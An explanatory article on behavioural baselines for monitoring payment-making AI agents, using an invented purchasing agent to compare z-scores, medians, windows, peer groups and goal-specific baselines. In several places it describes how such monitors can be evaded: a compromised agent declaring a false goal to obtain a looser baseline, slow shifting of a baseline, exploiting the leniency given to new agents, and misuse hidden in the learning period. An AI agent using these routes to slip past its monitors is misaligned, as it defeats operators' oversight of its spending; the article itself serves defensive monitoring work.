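# Behavioural baselines for monitoring autonomous agents: deviation, velocity and slow drift in transaction streams

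## Why an agent's payments are compared with its past

A behavioural baseline is a statistical summary of how a person, an account or a piece of software has acted in the past. Banks, telephone companies and computer security teams have used these summaries for decades to notice stolen cards, cloned phones and intruders. A program compares each new action with the summary and flags what does not fit. Operators can apply the same method to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, some of which can spend money. An agent that spends money leaves a transaction stream, a time-ordered record of its payments with the amount, payee, time, purpose and outcome of each.

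An agent has spending authority when it can commit its owner's money without asking for confirmation of each payment. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes agents that select services, accept quoted prices and settle payments without human involvement. Srivastava and Paul work at Gordon AI, and their paper presents a fraud detector for such agents. Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for this arrangement in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks wrote that consumers fear an agent may buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose money to fraud, and do not know whom they would turn to if that happened. In PYMNTS's own research, 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

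### One payment, from instruction to settlement

The worked example throughout is an invented purchasing agent, and its figures are also invented. The agent buys office supplies for a fictional firm, its operator, which forbids any single payment above $500. It makes 40 payments in an eight-hour day, or about one every twelve minutes. Its daily spending has a mean of $1,000, so the average payment is $25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily totals scatter around the mean, is $100. If the totals follow a bell-shaped curve, about two days in three fall between $900 and $1,100.

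Suppose the office manager wants a carton of printer paper for no more than $30, and the agent buys it through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification that Google Cloud announced for purchases by agents. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase where the person is absent when the agent pays. The agent drafts the constraints, in this case the item and the maximum price. A trusted screen displays them, and the manager proves her identity and signs before leaving. The signed document, called an open mandate, includes the agent's public key so that no other agent can use it.

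The agent assembles a cart with a merchant, and the merchant returns a signed version of it. The agent then records the exact purchase in a closed mandate and signs it with its own key. The credential provider, which controls access to the card or account, checks the payment against the manager's constraints and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the cart in the same way and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and signed receipts go back along the chain. Other systems have fewer steps. On x402, the payment standard behind the traffic that Srivastava and Paul study, a server answers a request with a price, and the agent pays before it receives anything. Nobody can reverse the payment once it has settled, meaning the money itself has been transferred.

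The verification rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* cover signatures, the links between documents and the constraints the user signed. They do not require anyone to compare a purchase with the agent's earlier purchases.

### Rules, known patterns and history

A fixed rule applies the same limit to every payer. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules that govern agents while they run, includes several such rules in a retail-banking example. The example requires escalation for a first payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee, prohibits payments to sanctioned parties, and triggers a detector after more than three payments within an hour. Rules like these are easy to explain and work from the first day, but they fit some payers badly. The invented agent makes five payments in an ordinary hour, so it would trigger the hourly detector all day.

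A known fraud pattern describes how earlier frauds looked. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, give two examples from credit cards: a sudden run of purchases of small electrical items or jewellery, which are easy to resell, and the immediate use of a new card in many places. Such patterns can detect only the kinds of fraud that have already happened.

Comparing a payment with the payer's history helps show whether it is normal for that payer. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, use telephone calls to explain why this is needed. In their example, half of a company's customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use copied New York phones in Los Angeles and copied Los Angeles phones in New York. The city of origin doesn't help an investigator detect fraud when all the calls are pooled, but a New York customer's sudden calls from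 Los Angeles stand out when the investigator looks at that account alone.

Three payments by the invented agent show how the methods divide the work.

| Payment | Rule: never above $500 | Known pattern: one invoice billed twice | Comparison with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| $505 to renew a software licence that has cost about $495 every month for a year | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| $25 for a carton of paper, the second payment on the same invoice | No flag | Flag | No flag |
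| $300 for toner, from a supplier that has never charged more than $40 | No flag | No flag | Flag |

On renewal days the agent buys less of everything else, so the daily total looks ordinary as well. Comparison with history misses the duplicate invoice because the agent often buys two cartons in a day. Srivastava and Paul make the same point about their own data, where paying twice for one purchase looks the same as buying the same thing twice in amount, service and timing. Only an identifier attached to the request distinguishes the two, and a summary of amounts and hours does not contain it. The toner costs twelve times the average payment, but it breaks no rule and resembles no fraud on file.

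Comparing payments with past behaviour supplements the other two methods. Bolton and Hand cite a 1994 observation that a small number of known attacks accounted for most computer break-ins, which is a good reason to keep looking for known attacks. Card issuers can combine known patterns with the customer's own past in a suspicion score, a number that rises as a payment looks more suspicious.

### Unusual, unauthorised and harmful

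Comparing a payment with the agent's past payments shows how unusual it is, but operators usually want to know whether it was unauthorised or harmful. A payment is unauthorised when it goes beyond what the operator has allowed, and harmful when it costs the operator money or does other damage. A payment can be unusual, unauthorised or harmful without being either of the others.

The office heating fails in January, and the manager tells the agent to buy eight heaters for $400 from an approved supplier at list price. The purchase is unusual because the agent has never bought anything like them, but the manager asked for it and the firm received the heaters it paid for.

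The $505 licence renewal is unauthorised because it exceeds the limit by $5, but nothing else is wrong with it. The firm needs the software, the price is right, and the agent has made nearly the same payment twelve times.

The regular paper supplier might charge $32.50 for the $25 carton. Srivastava and Paul build their case around such a seller, which has the correct web domain and settlement address and delivers the goods, but charges 30% above its own list price. The firm loses money even though the purchase is permitted. The amount does not look odd either, because honest prices also vary. In their simulated honest traffic, 14.6% of purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price. The problem is worse when a seller charges the full price and delivers a cheaper grade, because the payment record is then identical to that of an honest sale.

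An agent can cause harm within its permissions even when nobody is cheating. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the payment-dispute company Chargebacks911, uses "intent drift" to describe an agent that stays within its permissions but makes purchases the customer does not accept, sometimes because the customer no longer wants what they gave it permission to buy. His firm sells services for such disputes, but the gap he describes between permission and intent does appear in the paper example.

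These mismatches cause a monitor's errors. A monitor scores each payment and flags it when the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen. A false alarm is a flag on acceptable behaviour, and a miss is harmful or unauthorised behaviour that raises no flag. With a crude score, the payment amount, and a threshold of $100, the monitor catches the $300 toner, raises a false alarm on the heaters and misses the overpriced paper. Lowering the threshold to $30 catches the paper too, but also flags a large share of the agent's ordinary purchases, which average $25. Bolton and Hand caution that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish that a fraud has taken place, so flags serve to show a person which payments to investigate.

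### Evidence in one request and evidence in stored history

A monitor can apply the $500 rule using only the current payment, but it needs a record of earlier payments to flag the toner. Srivastava and Paul use the term request-level evidence for what a monitor can read from a single payment: the amount, the payee, the service's address and the proof that this agent may act for this owner. History-level evidence accumulates over many payments and includes velocity (the number or total value of payments in a stated period), the spread of the agent's own spending and changes in a seller's prices.

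If a request arrives without a valid signature, the monitor can refuse it, which engineers call failing closed. Little is lost, because an honest agent can resend the request with the signature attached. The monitor cannot treat a missing history the same way because, as Srivastava and Paul point out, "no history for this agent" describes every new customer.

If the invented firm switches on a monitor that refuses any payment it cannot compare with past purchases, the monitor will refuse every payment. The store of past purchases starts empty, and it stays empty because refused payments add nothing to it.

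Until a new agent has a payment history, it has to spend under other checks: fixed limits, signed constraints, a person's approval for larger sums, or a comparison with agents in similar roles. An attacker can exploit this period by registering a new agent, since new agents get the same leniency whether or not their owners are honest.

A monitor also has to group past payments by the right identifier. Srivastava and Paul found that every settlement in their production records had an agent identifier, but only 0.47% had a session identifier, which marks one continuous run of activity. A monitor that grouped those settlements by session would have had almost no history for comparison.

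### From intrusion detection to behaviour analytics

The general design dates from 1987, when Dorothy Denning proposed a model for detecting intruders on computer systems. Her model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour. A program matches each new entry in the system's log with the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. Researchers came to call searching for known attacks "misuse detection" and comparing users with their own profiles "anomaly detection".

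Telephone companies soon had a problem much like that of the hijacked agent. Mobile phones in the United States broadcast their identification numbers unencrypted, and a thief with fairly cheap equipment could copy the numbers into a second phone. Calls from that phone then appeared on the customer's bill among the legitimate ones. Fawcett and Provost built a system that learned indicators of fraud from call records, profiled each customer on those indicators and combined the results into an alarm. Single calls were too variable to judge, since honest customers sometimes make calls that look suspicious, so the system assessed a whole day of an account's calls at a time. *AI Approaches to Fraud Detection and Risk Management* (Fawcett, Haimowitz and colleagues, 1998) reports on a workshop where several fraud and intrusion researchers started from legitimate behaviour because examples of misuse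 are scarce and no collection of them is likely to be complete.

According to Bolton and Hand, by 1998 the telephone company AT&T held 350 million profiles and processed 275 million call records a day. Card issuers also found regular habits among their customers. A customer's cumulative spending, plotted over time, is often nearly a straight line, so a jump or a change of slope is worth checking. Some customers use one card only for petrol and another only for the supermarket, so a single purchase of the wrong type can trigger an alarm.

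Security vendors later sold the method as user behaviour analytics. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA, which extends the profiles from people to devices, applications, servers and data. An agent that makes payments fits this wider definition.

### What is different about agents

The first difference is speed. A thief with a stolen card spends as much as possible before the owner notices, but has to shop at a human pace. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on blockchain payments between agents, warns that a manipulated or misconfigured agent can move real assets quickly. If a fault made the invented agent repeat its average order once a second, it would spend $1,000 in 40 seconds, probably before anyone had opened the first flag. Srivastava and Paul acknowledge that overcharging and duplicate billing are old tricks in card payments,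 but consider it new that automated sellers can try them at machine speed.

Delegated authority weakens the checks that payment systems have relied on. According to AP2, those systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. An agent uses a credential that was issued to it, so an identity check passes even when the purchase is bad. Ogunsusi (2026) argues from this, in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, that a compromised agent can satisfy every authorisation policy while its payments fit no legitimate purchasing pattern. Ogunsusi works on fraud risk at American Express, and the supporting tests use simulated agents. Delegation also makes bad payments harder for the customer to identify. The owner of a cloned phone could read the bill and say which calls were not hers, but the office manager did not choose the agent's 40 purchases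 one by one and may not know which to dispute.

Bolton and Hand expect honest customers to change their habits gradually, but an agent's purchases may look different from the next payment onwards if its operator replaces the underlying model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to a new supplier's catalogue. Srivastava and Paul list configuration change among the things that only stored history can reveal. The invented firm therefore needs to log every such change with its date, because a monitor with only payment data cannot distinguish a new model from a hijacked agent.

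## Building a baseline from an agent's history

To build a baseline from history, an operator has to decide whose payments to collect, which features to record, how far back to look, how to summarise the record and when to update it. Each decision changes what counts as normal. A poor choice is easy to overlook because a badly built baseline still produces a score for every payment.

### Whose history

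The invented firm could keep one history for the purchasing agent, one for each session, one for each person the agent buys for, or one for the whole organisation. Suppose the firm also runs a second agent that books travel and makes five payments a day averaging $400. Together the agents make 45 payments a day totalling $3,000. A $400 payment is routine in their combined history but sixteen times the average in the purchasing agent's own history.

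*AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, security guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends a separate baseline for each agent. AWS argues that normal behaviour differs greatly between types of agent, so a generic threshold produces either false alarms or missed anomalies.

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about programs running on a computer. Some earlier detectors put all programs into one category, although the program `cat` mostly reads files and the web server `nginx` mostly handles network traffic. Yan and colleagues blame these broad categories for many false alarms and tie each profile to a particular program name, file path or network port. Their data are computer logs, not payments. A firm whose agents share one payment card cannot build separate profiles for them until each agent has its own identifier.

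A session history is suited to detecting faults that develop within one run, such as an order that keeps repeating, but it is empty at the start of each session. A history for each person carries over when the agent changes, but it mixes what the person bought by hand with what the agent bought. AT&T faced a similar choice in detecting telephone fraud. It attached its profiles to telephone numbers and used a second database to match the numbers to customers.

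### Which features

A feature is one measured property of a payment or a group of payments, such as the amount, the payee or the hour. The $300 toner stood out in the earlier example because the monitor compared it with the same supplier's past charges. If the monitor had recorded only amounts, it would have compared the toner with all the agent's past payments, including the $495 licence renewals, and $300 would have fallen within the range of those payments.

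Splitting the history more finely makes each comparison more specific but leaves less data for it. For example, if an agent makes 800 payments in a month and the monitor divides them among 20 suppliers, five weekdays and two halves of the day, the 200 resulting groups have an average of four payments each, which is too few to show much about what is normal.

*Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues at Lucent, shows how to reduce the number of probability distributions in a baseline for telephone calls. In their example, a monitor classifies each call by length (ten ranges), period of the day (two periods) and direction (incoming or outgoing). Describing all three together takes 31 distributions: one for length, ten for the period of the day given the length, and twenty for the direction given both. If the direction depends only on the period of the day, two distributions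 can replace the last twenty, reducing the total to 13. Cahill and colleagues keep separate distributions only if the distinction matters for many accounts and matters a great deal for at least some.

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) gives the most explicit list of features for AI agents, adapting user and entity behaviour analytics to them. It is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a working paper to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd submitted version 00 as an individual in April 2026, with a stated expiry date of 17 October 2026. The draft specifies a design but reports no tests. Its minimum baseline has seven fields.

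| Field | What it records | A change in the purchasing agent that would affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate per minute | Mean, standard deviation, and 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles | A fault repeats an order every second |
| Event category mix | The shares of payments, tool calls and other logged actions | Payments rise from a tenth of all actions to half |
| Tool diversity | Number of different tools used per unit of time | The agent starts calling five new services |
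| Cost per task | Tokens or computing cost for each task | Each order takes three times the usual computing |
| Payment recipient concentration | How unevenly payments are spread among payees | One supplier's share rises from 25% to 70% |
| Peer group membership | The groups an authority has confirmed | The firm moves the agent to travel booking |
| Operating schedule, if the agent has one | Activity by hour and weekday | The agent orders paper at 3 a.m. on Sunday |

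Sharif suggests measuring recipient concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. If four suppliers each receive 25% of the payments, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one receives 70% and the others 10% each, it rises to 0.52. The index doesn't take into account who the recipients are, so if an impostor replaced one of the four equal suppliers and received the same share, it would remain 0.25.

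The minimum list also has no field for the size of a payment. The $300 toner came from a known supplier during working hours, so it would not noticeably change any of the seven fields. In Sharif's example of an attack, an agent that normally pays around $40 starts paying $5,000, but the detection steps use the payment network, the recipient, the rate and the category mix, not the amount. The draft lets operators add fields, and an operator whose agent can spend money would need to add the amount.

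### Which period

Sharif's draft requires two baselines for each agent and a comparison of the agent's behaviour with both. It recommends a rolling window of 24 hours for the short-term baseline and a reference window of 90 days for the long-term one. The short-term baseline follows recent behaviour closely, and a growing gap between the two baselines can indicate that someone is deliberately shifting the agent's baseline.

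A 24-hour window of the purchasing agent's history normally contains 40 payments, but on Monday morning it contains none because the office was closed on Sunday. The monthly licence renewal looks new each time, because the previous one dropped out of the window weeks ago. A 90-day window contains about 64 working days, some 2,600 payments and three renewals. It also contains payments to suppliers the firm stopped using two months ago, so a new payment to one of them still looks ordinary.

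Neither window reaches back a year. If the firm buys heaters every January, both baselines will treat the purchase as unprecedented each time.

### Which summary, and when to update it

The simplest summary is the mean of a fixed-length window, such as the last ten working days. The monitor adds today's total, drops the oldest one and divides by ten. An exponentially weighted mean needs no stored list of past days. After each day the monitor calculates

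new mean = old mean + λ × (observation − old mean)

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly one observation moves the mean. Suppose the old mean is $1,000, today's spending is $1,200 and λ is 0.1. The difference is $200, one tenth of it is $20, and the new mean is $1,020. With λ at 0.5 the mean would jump to $1,100, and with λ at 0.02 it would rise only to $1,004.

A ten-day window of $1,000 totals also averages $1,020 after a $1,200 day. The two methods differ in how that day affects the baseline afterwards. In the table, every later day returns to exactly $1,000. The table also includes the median, the middle value when the ten totals are in order.

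| Ordinary days since the $1,200 day | Exponentially weighted mean, λ = 0.1 | Ten-day mean | Ten-day median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,020 | $1,020 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $1,012 | $1,020 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,007 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $1,002 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The window gives the expensive day full weight for ten days and then none, while the exponential mean reduces its weight by a tenth each day but never to zero. A monitor using the window may therefore classify the same payment differently from one day to the next, only because an old day has left the window.

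The median resists isolated extremes. If an agent spends $3,000 on one day out of ten and $1,000 on each of the others, the mean is $1,200 but the median is still $1,000. However, the median responds oddly to lasting change. When daily spending moves permanently from $1,000 to $1,200, the ten-day mean rises by $20 a day, while the median stays at $1,000 for four days, rises to $1,100 on the fifth and reaches $1,200 on the sixth.

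The monitor also has to update the spread. A common formula for the exponentially weighted variance, the square of the standard deviation, is (1 − λ) × (old variance + λ × difference²). For the $1,200 day this gives 0.9 × (10,000 + 0.1 × 40,000) = 12,600, so the standard deviation rises from $100 to about $112. That day raises the expected total and widens the range around it, so the monitor should score a day before adding it to the baseline. Otherwise the day will look more normal than it was.

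The interval between updates matters as much as λ. The agent makes five payments an hour, so if the monitor updated the mean payment amount after every payment with λ = 0.1, a payment from two hours earlier would have only 35% of the latest payment's weight.

### Account signatures

Telephone companies developed this kind of updating on a very large scale. *Signature-Based Methods for Data Streams* (Cortes and Pregibon, 2001) describes five years of work on signatures in the telecommunications industry, with examples from toll fraud. The abstract of a paper on the programming language *Hancock* defines a signature as an evolving customer profile computed from call records. AT&T used signatures to detect fraud and to choose marketing targets.

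Cahill and colleagues' signature estimates how likely each kind of call is for one account, usually as a histogram, a list of ranges with a probability for each. A new call raises the probability of the range it falls in and lowers the others. If each new call has a weight of 0.05, the monitor multiplies every probability by 0.95 and then adds 0.05 to the new call's range. A range with a probability of 20% would rise to 24%. A call made ten calls earlier has about 60% of the newest call's weight. With a weight of 0.02, it has 82%, so the signature is more stable but adapts more slowly.

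In one wireless application, the method reduced 33 gigabytes of call records for about 1.5 million customers to signatures of 200 bytes each, or about 300 megabytes in total. Computers could hold these signatures in main memory and check each call as it happened.

Cortes and Pregibon also discuss the trade-off between time-driven processing, which updates at fixed intervals, and event-driven processing, which updates after each call. Cahill and colleagues prefer updating after each call because a fixed-period summary cannot reveal fraud until the period ends. If the purchasing agent were hijacked at 9 a.m., an operator who checks its total at 5 p.m. would find out eight hours late.

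Updating the signature after every call could also make fraud look normal. Cahill and colleagues therefore use a suspicion score to decide which calls enter the signature. The monitor adds calls that look legitimate, leaves out highly suspicious ones, and adds mildly suspicious ones with a probability that falls as the score rises. This also makes the monitor slower to adjust to legitimate changes. If the office manager switched to a more expensive supplier, the monitor might leave the new prices out of the baseline for weeks and keep flagging them.

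### Peer groups

Bolton and Hand note that a monitor can derive expected behaviour from an account's own past or from similar systems. Their earlier technical report, from 2001, covers peer-group analysis, which compares similar accounts. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, Weston, Hand and colleagues describe a monitor that finds, for each card account, a group of accounts that have behaved similarly. On the assumption that the group will continue to track the account, the monitor flags the account if it departs strongly from the group.

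Suppose ten offices have similar purchasing agents, each spending about $1,000 a day, and in January all ten spend $1,800 a day. Each agent is eight standard deviations above its own mean but close to its peers, which suggests a shared cause. If only one agent spends $1,800 a day, the cause probably lies with that agent or its office.

Agents in a peer group may also change together because of a shared fault. If all ten run on the same model and a faulty update makes them overspend, they will still resemble one another, so comparing them will not reveal the problem. Peer groups work best when their members do not depend on the same software, suppliers and instructions, which may be difficult to arrange for agents that one company deploys.

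Sharif groups agents by purpose, deployment, software framework or role, and requires a recognised authority to sign the membership list and its validity dates. The signature is meant to stop an agent from claiming to belong to a group with looser habits. Weston and colleagues instead group accounts by observed behaviour, which should give closer matches but requires some history. A new agent can join a role-based group from its first payment.

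### Goals and action paths

An agent may behave differently because it has a different goal. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on model risk at Barclays, therefore propose a separate baseline for each goal. Their framework for supervising agents while they run, *MI9*, records how often different events occur under each goal, which tools the agent uses and the characteristics of its action sequences. If the agent's behaviour changes but its goal doesn't, MI9 treats the change as a warning sign.

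The purchasing agent might have one baseline for restocking cupboards and another for furnishing a new office. A $400 order for desks would be ordinary during furnishing but suspicious during restocking. A single baseline would combine both kinds of orders, so after a busy month of furnishing, large orders would fall within it at any time.

Relying on the agent to declare its goal is a weakness, because a compromised agent could announce that it is furnishing an office and get a more generous baseline. Wang and colleagues respond by adopting a new baseline only when the declared change fits the agent's behaviour and outside context, and by watching for manipulated goals. But consistency doesn't show that the operator approved the goal. An agent that announces a furnishing project and then buys furniture matches its declaration, even if the operator never asked for any. An instruction from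 the operator would be stronger evidence of approval.

Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios, and another instance from the same model family judged the results. The figure covers all six of MI9's mechanisms together, including fixed rules about the order of actions, so it does not measure how much the goal-specific baselines contributed.

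A baseline can also describe the steps an agent takes before making a payment. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds one from records of the sequence of tools an agent calls in normal runs. It arranges the tools in levels according to which normally leads to which, then splits long sequences into short units that recur across runs. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs.

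One of the two test agents submits procurement requests for a car manufacturer. It finds the right purchasing category, then the budget scale and sourcing method, and then calls a submission tool. A request submitted before the budget step fails the check on order, while one that follows the usual order but goes to the wrong category fails the check on conditions. A summary of payment amounts would probably not reveal either error.

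Liu and colleagues tested the method on 300 abnormal traces for each agent. With the language model GPT-OSS-120B, the method caught 93% of the abnormal procurement traces. The same model caught only 49% when it judged the traces without the learned structure. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT, the method caught 71%. The published precision and accuracy imply that the method with GPT-OSS-120B also flagged about 6% of the normal test traces. At that rate, the invented agent would trigger two or three false alarms a day if each of its payments produced one trace. In a separate exercise at a technology company, the method found 132 of 140 sequences that testers had altered.

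The learned paths resemble a list of permitted actions, but they come from what the agent did, and nobody approved them individually. The monitor will therefore flag a legitimate emergency route that never occurred in training and pass an improper shortcut that did. The shortcut will keep passing because, in this design, new data can add relationships between tools but cannot remove them.

### A new agent without history

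Cahill and colleagues build a new account's first profile from established, legitimate accounts. The first call or two determine which group of those accounts supplies the pattern for each feature, so a customer might begin with one group's call lengths and another group's calling hours. Every later call that does not look suspicious moves the profile towards the customer's own habits.

The borrowed starting point makes it possible to catch subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account without intending to pay. All the calls on such an account are fraudulent, so its history contains no legitimate calls for comparison.

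The invented firm could give a new purchasing agent in a second office the first agent's mean of $1,000 a day as its starting baseline. If the second office needs only $600 a day and λ is 0.1, the baseline falls to about $739 after ten days and $639 after 22. Until then, the agent could overspend by several hundred dollars a day and still look normal. A borrowed baseline that is too low would instead cause a run of false alarms in the first weeks.

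MI9 likewise borrows from similar goals where it can. When it can't, it starts with conservative thresholds, relaxes or tightens them as data accumulate, and relies on general anomaly detection in the meantime. Sharif's draft also lets an agent carry its history to another environment in a signed message that is valid for a limited period. This helps when an agent is new to one operator but has worked elsewhere, though not when it has never made a payment.

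### A learning period that already contains misuse

Many methods assume that the first stretch of history is clean. Yan and colleagues explicitly assume a short benign period in which to set up their profiles. Cahill and colleagues criticise Fawcett and Provost's method because it needs about 30 days of fraud-free calls and cannot be used for an account that suffers fraud before then.

Suppose the paper supplier has charged the agent $32.50 for a $25 carton since the first day. After a month, the baseline shows $32.50 as the normal price. If the supplier then charged $25, the monitor would be more likely to flag that price than the inflated one. Using the median would help if the supplier had overcharged on only ten days out of thirty, but it doesn't help here because every carton in the record was overpriced.

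Checking the learning period for known fraud is useful but incomplete. Bolton and Hand observe that unnoticed fraud gets labelled as legitimate, and that its extent may remain unknown. The operator also needs evidence from outside the history, such as published prices, delivery records or payments by other firms. With 800 payments in the first month, a person could at least check a sample from each supplier before approving the baseline.

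### A seasonal peak

If the firm spends $1,800 a day during the first week of January, a monitor with a $1,000 mean will flag every day that week. Mastercard, which sells a fraud-scoring product to banks, uses a similar example in its marketing, where the date helps make an unusual purchase plausible: a customer who usually buys mid-range clothing buys several luxury items during a seasonal sale.

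The most direct comparison for an agent's January spending would be its spending the previous January, provided it existed then and had similar work. Without that history, an operator can use a peer group if several offices share the same seasonal pattern. Sharif's operating-schedule field covers hours and weekdays, so an operator would have to add the time of year.

Cahill and colleagues used a modified update for timing features because all of Tuesday's calls arrive before any of Wednesday's. If a monitor updated its record of weekdays like any other histogram, Tuesday would seem increasingly common by Tuesday evening simply because it was the latest day.

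The peak also distorts the baseline after it ends. With λ at 0.1, five days at $1,800 raise an exponentially weighted mean from $1,000 to about $1,328. An agent that spends $1,300 a day in the second week of January then looks normal, although the reason for the extra spending has gone. The operator can avoid this by keeping the peak in a separate seasonal baseline.

### A model or prompt update overnight

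Suppose the firm installs a new model, and the next day the agent starts combining small orders. It makes ten payments of $100 instead of its usual 40 payments of $25. The daily total is still $1,000, so a baseline of totals shows no change. A baseline of individual amounts flags almost every payment, and a baseline of payment counts shows a sudden drop.

Sharif's draft requires signed records of new code, updated dependencies and changes of model version. An abrupt change without such a record produces a warning. If there is a record, the operator can decide whether to start a new baseline. The old one is worth keeping in case the firm reverses the update or needs to investigate what changed.

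A signed record shows that someone with the right key reported an update, but the new behaviour may still be unacceptable, and a hijacking that begins the same night could be mistaken for part of the change. For the first days after an update, the agent has little relevant history, much like a new one. The firm could run the new model on old orders without letting it pay, compare the proposed payments with the real ones, and set lower spending limits until it has enough new history.

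Some changes may leave no record. A firm that rents its model from another company may not know when that company changes it, and a supplier can redesign its catalogue without telling anyone. A warning about an unexplained shift is useful in these cases, but the cause may be innocent.

### Agents compared with human shoppers

Merchants and banks often cannot tell that an agent made a purchase, so they compare it with the habits of people. Albu (2026) reports on a webinar hosted by two payment companies, IXOPAY and Nuvei, where speakers said that agents shop faster than people, follow a more direct path and explore less. Risk systems treat this as atypical and decline some purchases that the customer authorised. The invented agent goes straight to the carton of paper, pays and leaves 40 times a day, which is normal for this agent but would be strange for an office worker.

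According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the fraud-prevention vendor Darwinium found that transactions involving agents on its network were rejected nine times as often as other purchases, and that only about one in four agentic transactions was declared as such. The ratio doesn't establish the actual rejection rates or how many of the rejected purchases were legitimate. If 0.5% of other purchases were rejected, the rate for agents would be 4.5%; if 5% were rejected, it would be 45%. Financial IT quotes the head of Chargebacks911, another vendor, as saying that most merchants' fraud systems were built to detect bad human behaviour and that a legitimate agent and a malicious bot look almost identical to them.

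Some rejections of agents are deliberate policy. In Darwinium's *Dawinium Research Captures Trends Causing an Agentic “Identity Crisis” in Digital Commerce* (2026), a survey of 500 senior professionals, 48% said their organisations allowed legitimate agent traffic by default and monitored it, while 31% said they proactively blocked it. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* describes deliberate restrictions at Amazon, eBay and Kohl's, and accidental blocking of shopping tools at Target. Only the accidental blocks could indicate a faulty baseline, though a simple anti-bot check might have caused them instead.

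Other rejections may be correct. Ionescu (2025), in *Fraud in the age of agentic*, cites figures from the fraud-prevention vendor Riskified on visitors who reached merchants through language models. This traffic was 2.3 times as risky as traffic from Google searches at a large ticket seller and 1.8 times as risky at an electronics merchant. These visitors include people who clicked a link in a chatbot, so the figures do not measure purchases by autonomous agents. They do give merchants a reason not to approve everything that arrives through an AI service.

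Monitors that use human baselines can also approve transactions they should decline. The Paypers reports that Riskified tested Instant Checkout, OpenAI's service for buying inside ChatGPT, and found that 34% of the data its fraud models normally use was missing. Riskified judged that a competent system should have declined some of the orders that went through. A monitor that relies on typing patterns or browsing history has little to compare when an agent supplies neither, so the outcome depends on how the monitor handles missing data.

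A separate baseline for agents would address both errors, but a merchant must first know which customers are agents. If three quarters of agents do not identify themselves, as Darwinium's network data suggest, their purchases will enter the baseline for people and gradually distort it. The speakers in Albu's report warned of the same effect on the figures that payment companies use to monitor merchants. A purchasing agent's operator has an easier task, because it knows that the agent made every payment and can compare the agent's behaviour with its own past behaviour.

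## Deviation of a payment from the baseline

A deviation score measures how far new behaviour lies from the baseline, either for one payment or for a group of payments, such as a day's total. There are several ways to calculate it, and they can give the same behaviour very different scores.

### A day of $1,350

Suppose the purchasing agent spends $1,350 in one day. The most familiar deviation score is the z-score, the distance from the mean counted in standard deviations:

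z = (observation − mean) / standard deviation = (1,350 − 1,000) / 100 = 3.5

If the daily totals follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve), the agent will reach 3.5 or more on about one day in 4,300, or about once in 17 years at 250 working days a year.

An extreme value can go undetected because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation used to score it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) point out in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* that when the n values used for the mean and standard deviation include the one being scored, no z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n. For ten values the limit is 2.85, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would never flag anything. If nine days at $1,000 were followed by one at $100,000, that last day would score 2.85.

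Scoring each day before adding it to the baseline removes this limit, but an extreme total already in the baseline can still make a new one look normal. Suppose the last ten totals, in order of size, were $850, $900, $940, $970, $990, $1,010, $1,030, $1,070, $1,130 and $3,000. Because of the $3,000 day, the mean is $1,189 and the standard deviation is $641, so a new total of $1,350 has a z-score of only 0.25.

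Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, the monitor lists how far each total lies from the median, ignoring the sign, and takes the middle of those distances. The median here is $1,000. The ten distances, in order, are 10, 10, 30, 30, 60, 70, 100, 130, 150 and 2,000, so the MAD is 65. The modified score is

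0.6745 × (1,350 − 1,000) / 65 = 3.6

The factor 0.6745 puts the result on roughly the same scale as a z-score when the data are normal. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a threshold of 3.5, so the monitor would flag the day. Extreme values can't move the median or the MAD arbitrarily far unless they make up about half of the history.

The modified score fails when more than half of the past amounts are identical, because the MAD is then zero and the monitor cannot divide by it. This matters for agents because an agent that pays $0.001 for each call to a data service produces long runs of identical amounts. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of x402 payments, describes fixed-price micropayments as the norm. For a fixed-price service, the operator could set a minimum spread by hand or flag any change of price.

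The empirical percentile is the share of past days that had a lower total, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the data. If the highest total in the last 64 working days was $1,240, then a day totalling $1,350 and a day totalling $13,500 get the same percentile, because both are above every past total. The history is also too short to support a figure like one day in 4,300. If the monitor counts the new day along with the old ones, it can report only that one day in 65 had a total this high.

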